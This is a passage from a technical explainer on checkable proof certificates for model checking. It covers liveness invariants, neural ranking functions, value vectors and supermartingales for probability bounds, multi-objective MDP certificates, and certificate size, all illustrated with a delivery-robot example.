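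The list of shoals, in the order rlive found them, is nearly the whole certificate. The proof rule requires that every step from the first *i* shoals stays within them, and that every step from an alarm state in those shoals leads into the first *i* − 1. A further invariant covers the part of the run before it enters any shoal. The position of the run's current shoal in the list works as a rank, because it never rises and it falls at every alarm. For the robot, shoal 1 could be the pair in which the robot is about to deliver and the automaton is in the alarm state, shoal 2 the pair one move earlier, and so on up to shoal 7. Each shoal would then hold the pair with one particular value of V, and L would be the further invariant.

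Sindoni and colleagues proved once in PVS that the rule is sound. For each new problem, the model checker nuXmv writes out the shoals and the further invariant, and a short Python script turns them and the circuit into a PVS theory. PVS then applies the rule, which leaves a list of logical formulas, and passes these to a solver called Yices.

They tested this on 53 problems from past hardware competitions, all of which nuXmv had already proved within 20 minutes. PVS confirmed 41 of them within an hour each and ran out of memory on the other 12. Checking a proof almost always took longer than nuXmv had taken to find it, whereas a party wants a certificate that is faster to check than to find. Most of the extra time went into type-checking, expanding definitions and similar work inside PVS, while Yices took about as long as nuXmv. A checker written for the purpose might remove much of the gap,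 though nobody has shown this for liveness.

Sindoni and colleagues say that only the theorem prover has to be trusted, not the model-checking algorithms. In practice, the Python script must also be trusted, and so must Yices, because PVS accepts its answers without a proof. The method handles only one alarm condition at a time, which is enough for the customer's requirement but not for every requirement.

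### Still no compulsory certificates in competitions

The liveness track of the 2025 hardware competition reused 264 circuits from 2017. nuXmv, the only competitor, solved 220 of them. Of those answers, 113 counted without proof, and the other 107 were violations, each reported with a run that the organisers' program could replay. The older version of abc solved 182. Preiner and colleagues wrote that future editions may require certificates for circuits that meet the requirement. Their results slides also list a liveness track for models with whole numbers as a plan for the next edition.

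The competition seems not to have run since, so as of October 2026 it still has no track that requires a certificate for every "eventually" answer. The gap is more in tools and formats than in theory, since nuXmv also produced the shoals for the PVS proofs. For now, a party with an "eventually" requirement has far less evidence about how often such certificates are wrong than a party with a "never" requirement, for which the 2024 and 2025 competitions checked more than 2,000 witness circuits.

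### Small neural networks as certificates

A prover can also train a neural network to be the certificate. This network is separate from the policy. It is a formula with adjustable numbers, and the prover searches for values that make it a valid proof. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues did this only for ranking functions. Their 2025 paper combines the ranking function and the invariant in one network.

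The network takes the values in the system's memory and outputs a whole number. It has a separate set of weights for each state of the automaton. States whose number is at or below a fixed threshold make up the invariant, and for those states the number is also the rank. The checker then needs only two conditions:

1. Every starting state has a number at or below the threshold.
2. From any state at or below the threshold, no step leads to a higher number, and a step from an alarm state leads to a number lower by at least 1.

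Since the number never rises, no step can leave the invariant. For the robot, the threshold could be 8. The network would output the ranks in the table of conditions wherever L holds, and 9 everywhere else.

The paper's example is a counter that starts at 0. One signal must stay on until another comes on, which happens when the counter reaches 60. The rank starts at 61, falls by 1 at each tick and is 1 when the second signal comes on. After that the rank stays at 0, although the counter keeps running.

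To find the weights, the prover alternates between learning and checking. The optimisation program Gurobi looks for weights that meet the two conditions on an initially empty list of sample states and steps. The solver Bitwuzla then searches the whole state space for a state or step that breaks either condition. If it finds none, the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the example goes on the list and Gurobi tries again. The search starts with a plain linear formula and adds a neuron each time Gurobi fails, with at most five attempts. A party does not need to trust the learning, because the final check covers every state. The weights are whole numbers, which avoids the rounding errors that can make proofs about neural networks unreliable.

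Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 634 tasks built from eleven hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The table shows how many tasks each program solved.

| Kind of requirement | Tasks | New network method | nuXmv | rIC3 | abc | 2024 network method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 | not applicable |
| Eventually | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 | 172 |
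| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 | not applicable |

The network method solved the most "eventually" and combined tasks, while the older tools are still slightly better on "never" requirements. With seven seconds per task, the network method solved as many "eventually" tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. It was at least ten times faster than the best of the other programs on 46% of the "eventually" tasks and 52% of the combined ones. Every other program ran out of time on 18% of the combined tasks. These times include both finding and checking the certificate.

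The results depend a good deal on the design. On one of the eleven designs, the method solved none of the 16 "eventually" tasks, while nuXmv solved 12. Linear formulas alone were enough for 48% of all tasks, and letting the prover add neurons raised this to 87%. Most failures came from the learning step, where Gurobi sometimes crashed or returned slightly wrong weights. When the solver Z3 did the learning instead, the method solved 96% of the tasks, but Gurobi was about seven times faster on average.

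A larger caveat is that the designs are the size of textbook examples, and the researchers wrote many of the requirements themselves. They note that the results may not carry over to other kinds of system. The method does not yet handle software with procedure calls or data structures that grow. A policy that is a large neural network would make the final check much harder, as it would for a witness circuit.

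*Toward Liveness Proofs at Scale* provides some evidence from a more realistic system. It reports that a method using relational rankings worked on a model of a processor's memory subsystem in an industrial case study, without splitting the problem into separate modules. Engineers on that project had found an existing way of proving liveness excessively difficult, even though they already had working proofs of the "never" requirements.

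## What proves a bound on a probability?

The insurer requires the chance of a logged bump against the doorway to be at most 5% per round trip. An invariant can't prove this, because some runs contain a bump. The insurer's certificate instead gives each state a number between 0 and 1, meant to be an upper bound on the probability that the robot, starting from that state, bumps the doorway before the trip ends. The full list of numbers is called a *value vector*.

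The model needs two extra states for this requirement. A bump leads to "bumped", docking leads to "trip over", and the robot never leaves either state. Without "trip over", the probability would cover bumps on all future trips, and a robot that travels for ever is almost certain to bump the frame at some point.

The checker tests three things:

1. The value of "bumped" is 1.
2. The value of every other state is at least the probability-weighted average of its successors' values.
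3. The value of the start is at most 0.05.

The second test is x(*s*) ≥ Σ P(*s*, *t*) · x(*t*), where x(*s*) is the value of state *s*, P(*s*, *t*) is the probability of a step from *s* to *t*, and the sum runs over all successors *t* of *s*.

### The insurer's certificate

The prover needs only eight numbers for the 72 original states, because the value depends on position and direction and not on the battery.

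| State, at any battery level | Value | Average over successors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound, cell 0 or 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Equal |
| Outbound, cell 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 | Smaller |
| Outbound, cell 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Equal |
| Returning, cell 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Equal |
| Returning, cell 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 | Equal |
| Returning, cell 2 or 1 | 0 | 0 | Equal |
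| Flat robot standing still | v | v | Equal |

The start has value 0.04, which is below 0.05, so the insurer accepts. In the last row, a flat robot is its own successor, so its average equals its value and the test succeeds. The certificate therefore holds on all 72 states without lemma L, which the resident and the customer both rely on. The insurer doesn't need the lemma because a robot that has stopped can't bump anything.

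To see why the numbers bound the probability, suppose many robots start at the dock, and each robot's score is the value of its current state. The second test means the average score can't rise from one step to the next, so it is never above 0.04. A robot that has bumped has a score of 1 and every other robot has at least 0, so the share of robots that have bumped is at most the average score, and thus at most 0.04, however many steps have passed.

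The numbers 0.04, 0.02 and 0 are also the expected number of bumps still to come, at 0.02 for each remaining crossing. The chance of at least one bump is never more than the expected number of bumps, so the vector gives a valid upper bound. The bound of 0.04 is slightly higher than the exact probability, which is 1 − 0.98², or 0.0396.

A prover who claimed 0.03 for the three outbound cells before the doorway would fail at cell 2, where the average is 0.0396, above the claimed 0.03. A prover who wrote 1 everywhere would pass the averaging test but fail at the start. Raising a single value can also invalidate a certificate. If cell 3 outbound had 0.05 instead of 0.02, the average at cell 2 would be 0.069, above cell 2's value of 0.04.

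*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines certificates of this kind for every finite MDP. If the prover takes the largest average among the actions available in each state, the bound holds for every policy. The robot's 5% bound would not hold for every policy if the model let the robot turn round anywhere, because it could then reach cell 2 with 6 units left and use them all going back and forth through the doorway, with a bump probability of 1 − 0.98⁶, about 11%. If the prover takes the smallest average instead, the certificate proves only that some policy stays within the bound. For a certificate about one particular policy, the checker first removes every action the policy does not choose, as in the insurer's table.

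### Why lower bounds are harder

Suppose the customer also requires the robot to complete each round trip without a bump with probability at least 95%. This is stronger than the insurer's requirement, because a robot whose battery runs out in the corridor has avoided a bump but has not completed the trip.

The obvious certificate reverses the inequality. "Trip over" has value 1, "bumped" has value 0, and every other value must be at most the average of its successors. The prover could offer 0.96 for outbound cells 0 to 2, 0.98 for cells 3, 4 and 3 on either side of the delivery, and 1 for the last two cells. The tight test is again at cell 2, where 0.96 must be at most the average, 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604.

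These values also pass the check for a robot that never completes a trip. With a 7-unit battery, the robot goes flat in cell 1 on its way back. The flat state's only successor is itself, so its value of 1 equals the average over its successors, and every earlier state passes as before. The certificate would therefore wrongly give a 96% chance of completing a trip.

Chatterjee and colleagues explain the difference with fixed points, which are vectors where every value equals its average. There can be many fixed points, always including the vector of all 1s, and the true probabilities are the smallest. By a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, a vector whose values are all at least their averages lies above the smallest fixed point, and so above the true probabilities. A vector whose values are all at most their averages lies below the largest fixed point, which may be far above the true probabilities.

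To fix this, they add a ranking function that is weaker than the customer's V. The rank of "trip over" is 0. Any other state's rank must be at least 1 more than the lowest rank among its successors, so only one successor has to be closer to "trip over". A state may have infinite rank, but then its value must be 0. A flat robot stays flat, so its rank must be at least 1 more than itself. Only an infinite rank satisfies that, so its value is 0. In the 7-unit robot, this forces every earlier value to 0 as well, and the false certificate fails.

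For the real robot, the rank can be the number of moves left until it docks, from 8 at the start to 1 in the last cell. The prover can assign these ranks and the values above to the eight states in L, and give every other state a value of 0 and an infinite rank. So for the same doorway, the upper bound is independent of L, while the lower bound uses it.

A certificate can bound expected costs in a similar way. If each bump costs the insurer £200, the expected cost is £4 per crossing. The certificate gives each state a sum of money that is at least the state's own expected cost plus the average of its successors' sums, and the start state gets £8. In the version that Chatterjee and colleagues treat as standard, a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost, so an upper bound on the largest expected cost also needs a ranking function to show that the robot can always get back to the dock.

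### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a certificate with probabilities fail, a problem that invariants avoid. Computers usually store numbers in binary to about 16 significant digits, and neither 0.02 nor 0.98 has an exact binary form.

Suppose the prover wants to use the exact value at cell 2 instead of the looser 0.04. A program that calculates 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 in double precision, rounding after each operation, gets about 0.0395999999999999963. The true average is slightly above 0.0396, so the calculated value is too small by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the certificate is invalid.

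Although an error of that size doesn't matter to the insurer, the checker can't use the same rounded arithmetic or accept tiny shortfalls. A run may have any number of steps, so the argument about average scores fails if the score can rise even slightly at each step. For example, if a robot stays parked beside the doorway forever, and each second something knocks it against the frame with probability 10⁻¹⁸, a bump is certain to happen eventually. If the prover claims a score of 0.05, the average score one second later is 10⁻¹⁸ + (1 − 10⁻¹⁸) × 0.05, which is slightly more than 0.05, so an exact checker rejects the claim. In double precision, the sum rounds to 0.05, so a checker that used it would accept a 5% bound on the probability of a bump that is certain to happen.

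Chatterjee and colleagues therefore write every probability and value as a fraction of whole numbers, and their checker uses exact arithmetic. They proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, that an accepted certificate implies the bound. Isabelle then generated the checker in Standard ML from the verified definitions. The proof does not cover the software that builds the MDP from a higher-level description, or the code that writes and reads the files.

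Rounded arithmetic is still useful to provers because exact fractions can grow very long during a search. A common method, interval iteration, starts one vector at 0 everywhere and another at 1 everywhere. It repeatedly replaces each value by the average of its successors, so the two vectors approach the true values from below and above. With exact arithmetic, every intermediate vector would pass the averaging test and the prover could stop at any point, but with rounded arithmetic many of them fail.

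The paper tests two remedies, both of which slow the search down. *Safe rounding* always rounds up in the upper vector and down in the lower one. *Smoothing* mixes a fraction of the old value into each new one, so that the values keep moving in one direction by more than the rounding error. For a prover who can accept a looser bound, leaving some slack is simpler. The insurer's 0.04 exceeds the average at cell 2 by 0.0004, far more than any rounding error.

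### Experiments on the benchmark set

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems, and ran it on the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of probabilistic models with reference results. For each model, Storm had to certify an upper and a lower bound for every state, with a relative difference of at most one in a million. Each run was limited to four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes.

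One study compared seven variants of interval iteration with policy iteration in exact arithmetic, which improves a policy step by step and solves a system of equations each time. Policy iteration never produced an invalid certificate. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many, and safe rounding and smoothing each reduced the number. The best variant combined the two and kept 5% of the old value at each step.

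Between them, the exact method and this variant solved and certified 396 of 447 instances. (The paper's two groups, 366 instances from the benchmark set and 71 extra models with more difficult structure, add up to only 437.) Each method solved many instances that the other could not.

Producing certificates typically took up to twice as long as the exact method alone and 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration alone. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and models with more than 10 million usually ran out of time. The verified checker took a few seconds for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, much of it spent reading the files. The certificates exposed bugs in the software while the team was writing it, much as they did in the hardware competition.

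These results are fairly strong evidence that parties could check probability bounds on models of moderate size. But the set consists mostly of standard models, and a policy in a realistic setting could easily need more than 10 million states.

### One vector for several parties

So far, each bound has had its own value vector. *Multi-objective* certificates cover several bounds at once. They matter when nobody has chosen a policy yet and the parties want to know whether any policy could satisfy all the bounds.

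Suppose the building has a detour that avoids the doorway, and the robot chooses a route at the dock for each trip. Let the chance of a bump on a trip through the doorway be a round 4%.

| Route | Bumped, on time | No bump, on time | No bump, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Detour | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The insurer now wants at least 97% of trips to be free of bumps, and the customer wants at least 85% to be on time. Always taking the doorway fails the insurer's requirement, with 96% of trips free of bumps. Always taking the detour fails the customer's, with 80% on time. Choosing between them by coin toss satisfies both, with 98% free of bumps and 90% on time.

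*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) presents the certificate for such a claim as one vector y. For each state *s* and each action *a* available there, the entry y(*s*, *a*) stands for the expected number of times the robot takes *a* in *s*. In the basic form, every run can finish in an end state, and each party *i* names a set Gᵢ of end states that it wants the run to reach with probability at least λᵢ.

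| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Shared, for each state *s* that is not an end state | Σₐ y(*s*, *a*) ≤ start(*s*) + Σ P(*t*, *b*, *s*) · y(*t*, *b*) |
| Party *i* | Σ P(*s*, *a*, Gᵢ) · y(*s*, *a*) ≥ λᵢ |

The sum on the right of the shared condition runs over all states *t* and actions *b*, and start(*s*) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. This is a flow condition, meaning the robot can't leave a state more often than it enters it or starts there. The party's condition sets a minimum for a weighted sum of the entries of y, where each weight is the probability that an action leads straight to one of the party's end states. All entries of y must be at least 0. In the paper's notation, the two conditions are Aᵀy ≤ δ and Tᵀy ≥ λ.

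For the robot, the coin toss gives y(doorway) = y(detour) = 0.5, and the conditions become:

- Shared: 0.5 + 0.5 ≤ 1.
- Insurer: 0.96 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.98, which is at least 0.97.
- Customer: 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.90, which is at least 0.85.

Each party has only one sum of its own, but it must also check the shared part. Suppose a dishonest prover sends y(doorway) = 0.9 and y(detour) = 0.12. The insurer's sum is 0.984 and the customer's is 0.996, so both look like good probabilities. No policy achieves them, because the two entries add up to 1.02 and the robot would have to leave the dock more often than it arrives. In a large model, checking the shared part is nearly all the work because it has a condition for every state, and each party must either repeat that work or trust someone else's check.

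Upper bounds need a different form, because a y with 0 everywhere would satisfy both the shared flow condition and an insurer's condition that "the sum for bumps is at most 0.03". Baier and colleagues therefore reverse the inequality in that flow condition for upper bounds, so that the flow out of a state is at least the flow in. This works only if no policy can avoid the end states forever, because such a policy would visit some state infinitely often, which can't be represented by a finite y. The alternative is to restate "at most 3% with a bump" as "at least 97% without one", as in the example.

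If no policy satisfies everyone, the prover can certify that instead. Suppose the insurer wants 99% and the customer 90%. If we weight the insurer's probability by 5 and the customer's by 1, the doorway scores 5 × 0.96 + 1 = 5.8 and the detour scores 5 + 0.8 = 5.8, so no mixture of the two can exceed 5.8. Meeting both demands would require at least 5 × 0.99 + 0.9 = 5.85. In a larger model, the certificate consists of a weight for each party and an upper bound for each state on the weighted score from there on. The parties then know they have to change their requirements, and that a better search for policies would not help.

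### From some policy to the deployed policy

The vector y proves that a policy meeting all the bounds exists. One such policy takes each action in a state with probability proportional to that action's entry in y. For the robot, this policy is the coin toss. But the developer may have installed a policy that always takes the doorway. The certificate would still be correct and both parties would accept it, although 4% of the real trips would have a bump.

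One extra condition fixes this when the deployed policy chooses its action from the current state alone. If the policy takes action *a* in state *s* with probability σ(*s*, *a*), the checker also requires, for every state and action:

y(*s*, *a*) = σ(*s*, *a*) · Σ_b y(*s*, *b*)

The sum runs over all actions *b* available in *s*. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, the condition requires the entries for the other actions to be 0. The policy extracted from y then agrees with the deployed one in every state with a nonzero entry in y. For the doorway robot, y(detour) must be 0, so the insurer's sum is at most 0.96 and the certificate fails, as it should. Baier and colleagues omit this condition because they ask only whether a suitable policy exists. If a policy remembers earlier events, the model's states must include that memory.

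Fixing the policy in the model first is often simpler. One of Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates for lower bounds includes a policy and proves the bound for the model restricted to that policy's actions. No choices remain in that model, so the parties' bounds are separate claims, and each party can receive its own value vector with no flow conditions to share. The multi-objective certificate is more useful earlier, while the parties are still negotiating.

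Baier and colleagues tested a Python prototype on models of 184 to 14,727 states with two to five requirements. These included network protocols, a shared coin and a version of the dining philosophers, a classic resource-sharing puzzle. Gurobi found the certificates in less than 2 seconds on average for every model, but setting up the equations took up to 72 seconds. Storm answered most of the same questions in less than 0.1 seconds without certificates. These tests show that the method works but give little indication of how fast a polished tool would be.

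### Requirements about endless runs

The basic form above covers requirements about which end state a run reaches. Many parties have requirements about runs that never end, such as "deliveries continue forever with probability at least 99%". Such requirements are *ω-regular* if an automaton that reads the endless run can decide them. Every requirement that can be written in linear temporal logic is ω-regular.

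*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the certificates to these requirements. The prover combines the model with one automaton for each requirement. In an endless run, the combined system almost surely settles into an *end component*, a set of states where it can stay forever and reach any state from any other. Whether the run meets a requirement depends only on which states it keeps visiting.

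The certificate shows that the prover has found the right components. For each component, it names a central state and gives every state two numbers. The first falls along some path from that state to the central state, and the second rises along some path from the central state to that state. For the delivery robot, the eight states of the normal round trip form an end component. If the dock is the central state, the two numbers can be the moves left until docking and the moves since leaving the dock. A further ranking function shows that the components are as large as possible.

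The prover then shrinks each component to a single state and adds exits from it. Taking an exit means staying in the component forever and meeting a particular combination of requirements. As before, the vector y shows which exits the run reaches.

Proving that some policy meets all the bounds is easier than proving that none does. To prove that one does, the prover only has to show that each exit it uses is real, whereas to prove that none does, it must show for every exit it left out that no part of the component meets that combination. The certificates grow linearly with the size of the combined model and exponentially with the number of requirements. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable component exists is NP-complete, so short proofs that none exists are unlikely in general. The exponential factor is small with three parties but could make the method impractical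 with thirty.

The 2025 software builds on Storm and uses exact arithmetic. Certifying the largest end components added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of 167 models from the benchmark set. In the worst cases, which had more than 15 million states or very many components, certification almost doubled the time or exceeded the ten-minute limit. On 165 instances of multi-objective requirements, producing the full certificate often took at most twice as long as computing the answer alone, but some instances were much slower.

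Baier and colleagues also compared their certificates with those of Chatterjee and colleagues on 72 instances with a single requirement. Both tools produced valid certificates every time, but the value vectors were faster to compute because the other method also has to calculate the expected visits.

### Continuous systems

All these certificates list a number for each state, which is impossible if a state includes a real number such as a distance or a speed. The prover must then supply a formula instead, usually for a *supermartingale*, which is a quantity whose expected value after the next step is never greater than its value now. The insurer's value vector is a supermartingale for a finite model.

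For example, suppose that a robot on a loading platform is d metres from the edge, where d can be any positive number. Each second, a faulty motor moves it 1 metre away from the edge with probability 2/3 and 1 metre towards it with probability 1/3. The prover claims that V(d) = 2⁻ᵈ bounds the probability that the robot ever falls off. The checker needs to confirm that V is never negative, that V is at least 1 when d is 0 or less, and that the average after a step is at most V(d). The average is

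2/3 · 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ + 1/3 · 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ = (1/3 + 2/3) · 2⁻ᵈ = 2⁻ᵈ

so the condition holds with equality for every d. A robot that starts 5 metres from the edge falls off with probability at most 1/32, about 3.1%. From 4.5 metres, the bound is about 4.4%. One line of algebra covers infinitely many states, and the reason it works is the same as for the insurer's scores.

Real systems rarely have such a simple formula. Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as supermartingales, but the checker must then confirm the condition at every point of a continuous space. It can do this by testing a grid of points and requiring a safety margin at each. If neither V nor its average after a step can change by more than K per metre, and the grid points are h metres apart, then a margin of K · h at each point guarantees the condition in between. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of dimensions.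 A grid with 1,000 points in each direction has a million points for a position and a speed, and a trillion for two positions and two speeds. Parties could divide the grid among themselves, but each would then have to trust the others' tests.

Two papers from 2025, both discussed by Baier and colleagues, extend supermartingales from single events to ω-regular requirements with a probability bound. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, combines a supermartingale with a *stochastic invariant*, a set of states that the system leaves with at most a known probability. If the requirement almost surely holds on runs that stay in the set, it fails with at most that probability overall. According to Baier and colleagues, these certificates are sound, and they are complete for some classes of systems, including finite ones. Completeness means that a certificate exists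 whenever the bound is true. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control*, by Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, gives certificates that are sound but incomplete, so a true bound may have no certificate.

Neither method covers several requirements at once. This matters little for a deployed policy, because each party can receive its own supermartingale. But the two papers contain no equivalent of the vector y for parties who are still looking for a policy that suits them all.

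## How small can a certificate be?

The resident's certificate is two lines about the battery, whereas a value vector for the same robot with twenty extra sensors could have 75 million entries. A party that has to download and store a certificate cares about that difference. But a certificate's size says little unless the party also knows how much work it leaves to the checker. For the resident's requirement, the prover could send any of the following:

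| What the prover sends | What the resident's program must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Search for an invariant itself |
| Lemma L | Solve three SAT queries |
| Lemma L and a proof that each query is unsatisfiable | Check every line of the proofs |
| A list of the eight states that satisfy L | Follow one step from each state |

The size of the model is also ambiguous, because it can mean the size of its description or its number of states. The robot with twenty sensors has 28 latches, and each further sensor adds one latch but doubles the number of states. A certificate counts as small if it is about as large as the model's description, however many states the model has. Even a small certificate can be slow to check, as were two witness circuits in the study by Froleyks and colleagues that were 20% smaller than their models.

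### Some requirements have no short invariant

An invariant is short if its size stays below some fixed power of the size of the model's description, such as its square. Some true "never" requirements probably have no short invariant, for reasons from complexity theory.

Deciding whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and "complete" means that every problem in the class translates into this one. For example, a circuit can try every line of play from a position in the board game Hex. This takes an enormous number of steps, but the circuit only has to store the line it is currently trying. If the circuit enters a forbidden state when it finds that the first player can force a win, then an invariant for the circuit would prove that the first player can't.

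If every safe circuit had a short invariant, a circuit would be safe exactly when there exists a short formula such that, for all states, the three checks succeed. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes in which each level adds another "there exists" or "for all". Hex seems to need far more than two of these quantifiers, because a move wins if, for every reply, there exists another move, and so on to the end of the game. If short invariants always existed, two would be enough for Hex and everything else in PSPACE, and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most theorists believe that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

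Witness circuits and ranking functions don't avoid the problem, because their checks are also SAT queries. But the argument only concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular robot or policy is such a case. Most witness circuits in the 2024 hardware competition were small, but they came only from circuits that some program solved. The unsolved circuits may include some that have only very large certificates.

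Even a short invariant may need long proofs for its three queries. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) points out that certificates of unsatisfiability grow exponentially in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which few theorists expect. In practice, such proofs can take up petabytes.

A certificate's size also depends on its notation. Suppose an invariant includes the condition that an even number of the twenty sensors are on. Written as a list of "or" statements, the usual output of IC3, this condition takes 524,288 statements, one to exclude each combination with an odd number on. A circuit can compute it with 57 AND gates, which is one reason to let provers send circuits.

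### One number for every state

For probability bounds, the problem appears in ordinary cases. A value vector has one number per state. At 8 bytes per number, it takes about 600 megabytes with twenty sensors and would take more than 600 terabytes with forty, even though the insurer's numbers depend only on the robot's position and direction. Provers therefore look for a formula or data structure that produces the numbers on demand.

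A *decision diagram* tests one bit of the state at a time and ends at a number. For the insurer's certificate, six tests of position and direction are enough to reach one of the three values, 0.04, 0.02 or 0. The diagram does not test the battery or the sensors, so its size does not depend on the number of sensors.

The order of the questions can greatly affect a diagram's size. A diagram that tests whether two 20-bit numbers are equal needs 60 questions if they compare the numbers bit by bit, but about 3 million if they cover all of the first number before the second. The checker also has to compute the averages for the whole diagram at once, and the intermediate diagrams can be much larger than the certificate.

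Diagrams also grow when many states have slightly different values. If each of the twenty sensors changed the chance of a bump by its own small amount, the exact vector could contain over a million different numbers for the same position. A looser bound keeps the diagram small, because the old diagram with six questions is still a valid certificate as long as no combination of readings raises the chance of a bump above 0.02 per crossing.

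A *template* is a formula whose shape the prover fixes in advance, leaving only a few coefficients to find. The insurer's certificate fits the template "c times the number of crossings left", with c = 0.02. With the wrong template, the prover can fail to find a certificate even when the requirement is true. Suppose the prover only allows formulas of the form a + b × m, where m is the number of moves left until the robot docks. The best valid choice is (m − 1)/51, which gives 7/51 at the start, or about 13.7%. This is above the insurer's 5% limit, so the prover would have no certificate to offer, although the true probability is below 4%.

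Neural networks, such as those Giacobbe and colleagues trained, are more flexible templates whose coefficients are the weights. They save storage, but the checker must then verify the certificate with one hard query instead of state by state.

### Finding the part of the model that matters

The resident's proof doesn't use the sensors, so the prover can leave them out. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) gives an algorithm that finds which parts of a model a proof needs. These parts form an *inductive validity core*, a set that is enough to prove the requirement. *Chasing Minimal Inductive Validity Cores in Hardware Model Checking* (Berryhill and Veneris) applies the idea to circuits by replacing every gate outside the core with a free input, which can take any value at any step. If the requirement still holds, nothing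 outside the core can break it.

The procedure starts from an invariant and first deletes any facts the proof doesn't need. For example, IC3 might include the true fact that the battery never exceeds 8 units, but L passes all three checks without it. But deleting either line of L would make the second check fail.

Next, the program uses a SAT solver to prove that no step leads out of the invariant. Solvers can report which parts of a formula they used to rule out a solution, and the corresponding gates form a first core. The program then removes each gate in this core in turn and puts it back if the proof fails without it. The resulting core is minimal, meaning that no single gate can be removed, but starting from a different invariant might give a smaller one.

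The resident's proof needs all eight latches. Its core must include the robot's direction, because a robot that could turn round anywhere might run out of battery. The hardware tools don't handle probabilities, but the same reasoning shows that the insurer's proof needs only the four latches for position and direction, because its numbers don't depend on the battery.

Berryhill and Veneris tested their programs on 181 safe circuits from the 2017 hardware competition, with 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory for each. No program found a minimal core for 117 of the circuits, though some of these may have been too hard to prove safe in 15 minutes. Of the other 64, one version found at least one minimal core for 61, and the version that was best at finding a core guaranteed to be the smallest did so for 49. Three circuits had more than 1,000 minimal cores, so a prover that stops at the first one it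 finds may send a certificate much larger than necessary.

A core also shows a party why its requirement holds, which Berryhill and Veneris consider more useful to people than the invariant itself. If the robot never left the dock, the resident's core would contain the robot's position and nothing about its battery, so the resident could see that the proof didn't depend on how the robot manages its charge.

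### Same policy, different sizes

Suppose a large neural network now uses the sensors to choose the robot's direction at every move. A short rule, the guard, can overrule the network. The guard lets the robot move away from the dock only if its battery holds at least 2 units more than its distance from the dock in cells. Otherwise the robot must head back.

| Party | Does its proof need the network? | Reason |
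|---|---|---|
| Resident | No | The battery never falls below the distance to the dock, whatever the network chooses. |
| Customer | Yes | The network could turn back before cell 4 on every trip. |
| Insurer | Yes | The network could cross the doorway four times on one charge, with a 7.8% chance of a bump. |

The resident's invariant is "battery ≥ distance to the dock". A move away from the dock starts with at least 2 units to spare, uses 1 and adds 1 to the distance, so the invariant still holds. A move back reduces both numbers by 1. The certificate is therefore the same size whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion, and it remains valid if the developer retrains it.

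The customer's requirement mentions only arrivals at cell 4, but its proof depends on everything that can influence the network's choices. The size of a certificate therefore depends less on the requirement's wording than on how much of the system could misbehave without breaking the requirement. Developers can influence this, for example by adding a second rule that makes the robot complete each delivery once it sets off. Parties can too. For example, if the insurer accepted 8% instead of 5%, its proof would no longer need the network.

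### Leaving work to the checker

A party that doesn't trust its SAT solver can ask for a proof that each query is unsatisfiable. The simplest kind is a *resolution proof*, a list of "or" statements called clauses. If the list contains "A or x" and "B or not x", then "A or B" can be added. The last clause is the empty clause, which is always false, so the original formula can't be true either. Solvers have had to produce proofs in the SAT competitions for almost a decade, according to Froleyks and colleagues, and a single invalid proof disqualifies a solver from the main track.

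A solver derives many clauses that turn out to be useless. A trimming program starts at the empty clause, marks the lines that clause follows from, then marks the lines those follow from, and so on back to the original formula. It deletes everything it hasn't marked. But trimming can't help when the proof needs most of its lines, and some proofs are enormous. A 2016 computer proof about colouring whole numbers, the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, takes up 200 terabytes.

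The prover can also omit steps that the checker can easily reconstruct. In a *reverse unit propagation* proof, the checker assumes that a new clause is false and derives the forced consequences one by one until it reaches a contradiction. One line can replace as many resolution steps as the formula has variables. This makes the file smaller, but the checker has to find those steps again.

Work on proof-carrying code went further in 2001, when Necula and Rahul replaced the proof with a stream of bits that they called an oracle. The checker searches for the proof on its own, and whenever several rules could apply, it reads the next few bits to find out which one to use. If four rules fit, two bits are enough, and if only one fits, the checker needs none. In an example policy from a textbook chapter by Necula, only one of the policy's own rules can prove that a memory address is valid, so the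 oracle could skip that choice.

Earlier proofs were long partly because they spelled out formulas the checker could have worked out. To prove "P and Q", the older format gave P, Q, a proof of P and a proof of Q, although the checker already knew P and Q. When Necula and Rahul used oracles to verify the type safety of programs compiled from Java, the oracles averaged 12% of the size of the code and were 30 times smaller than earlier proofs. Those proofs must therefore have been about 3.6 times as large as the code.

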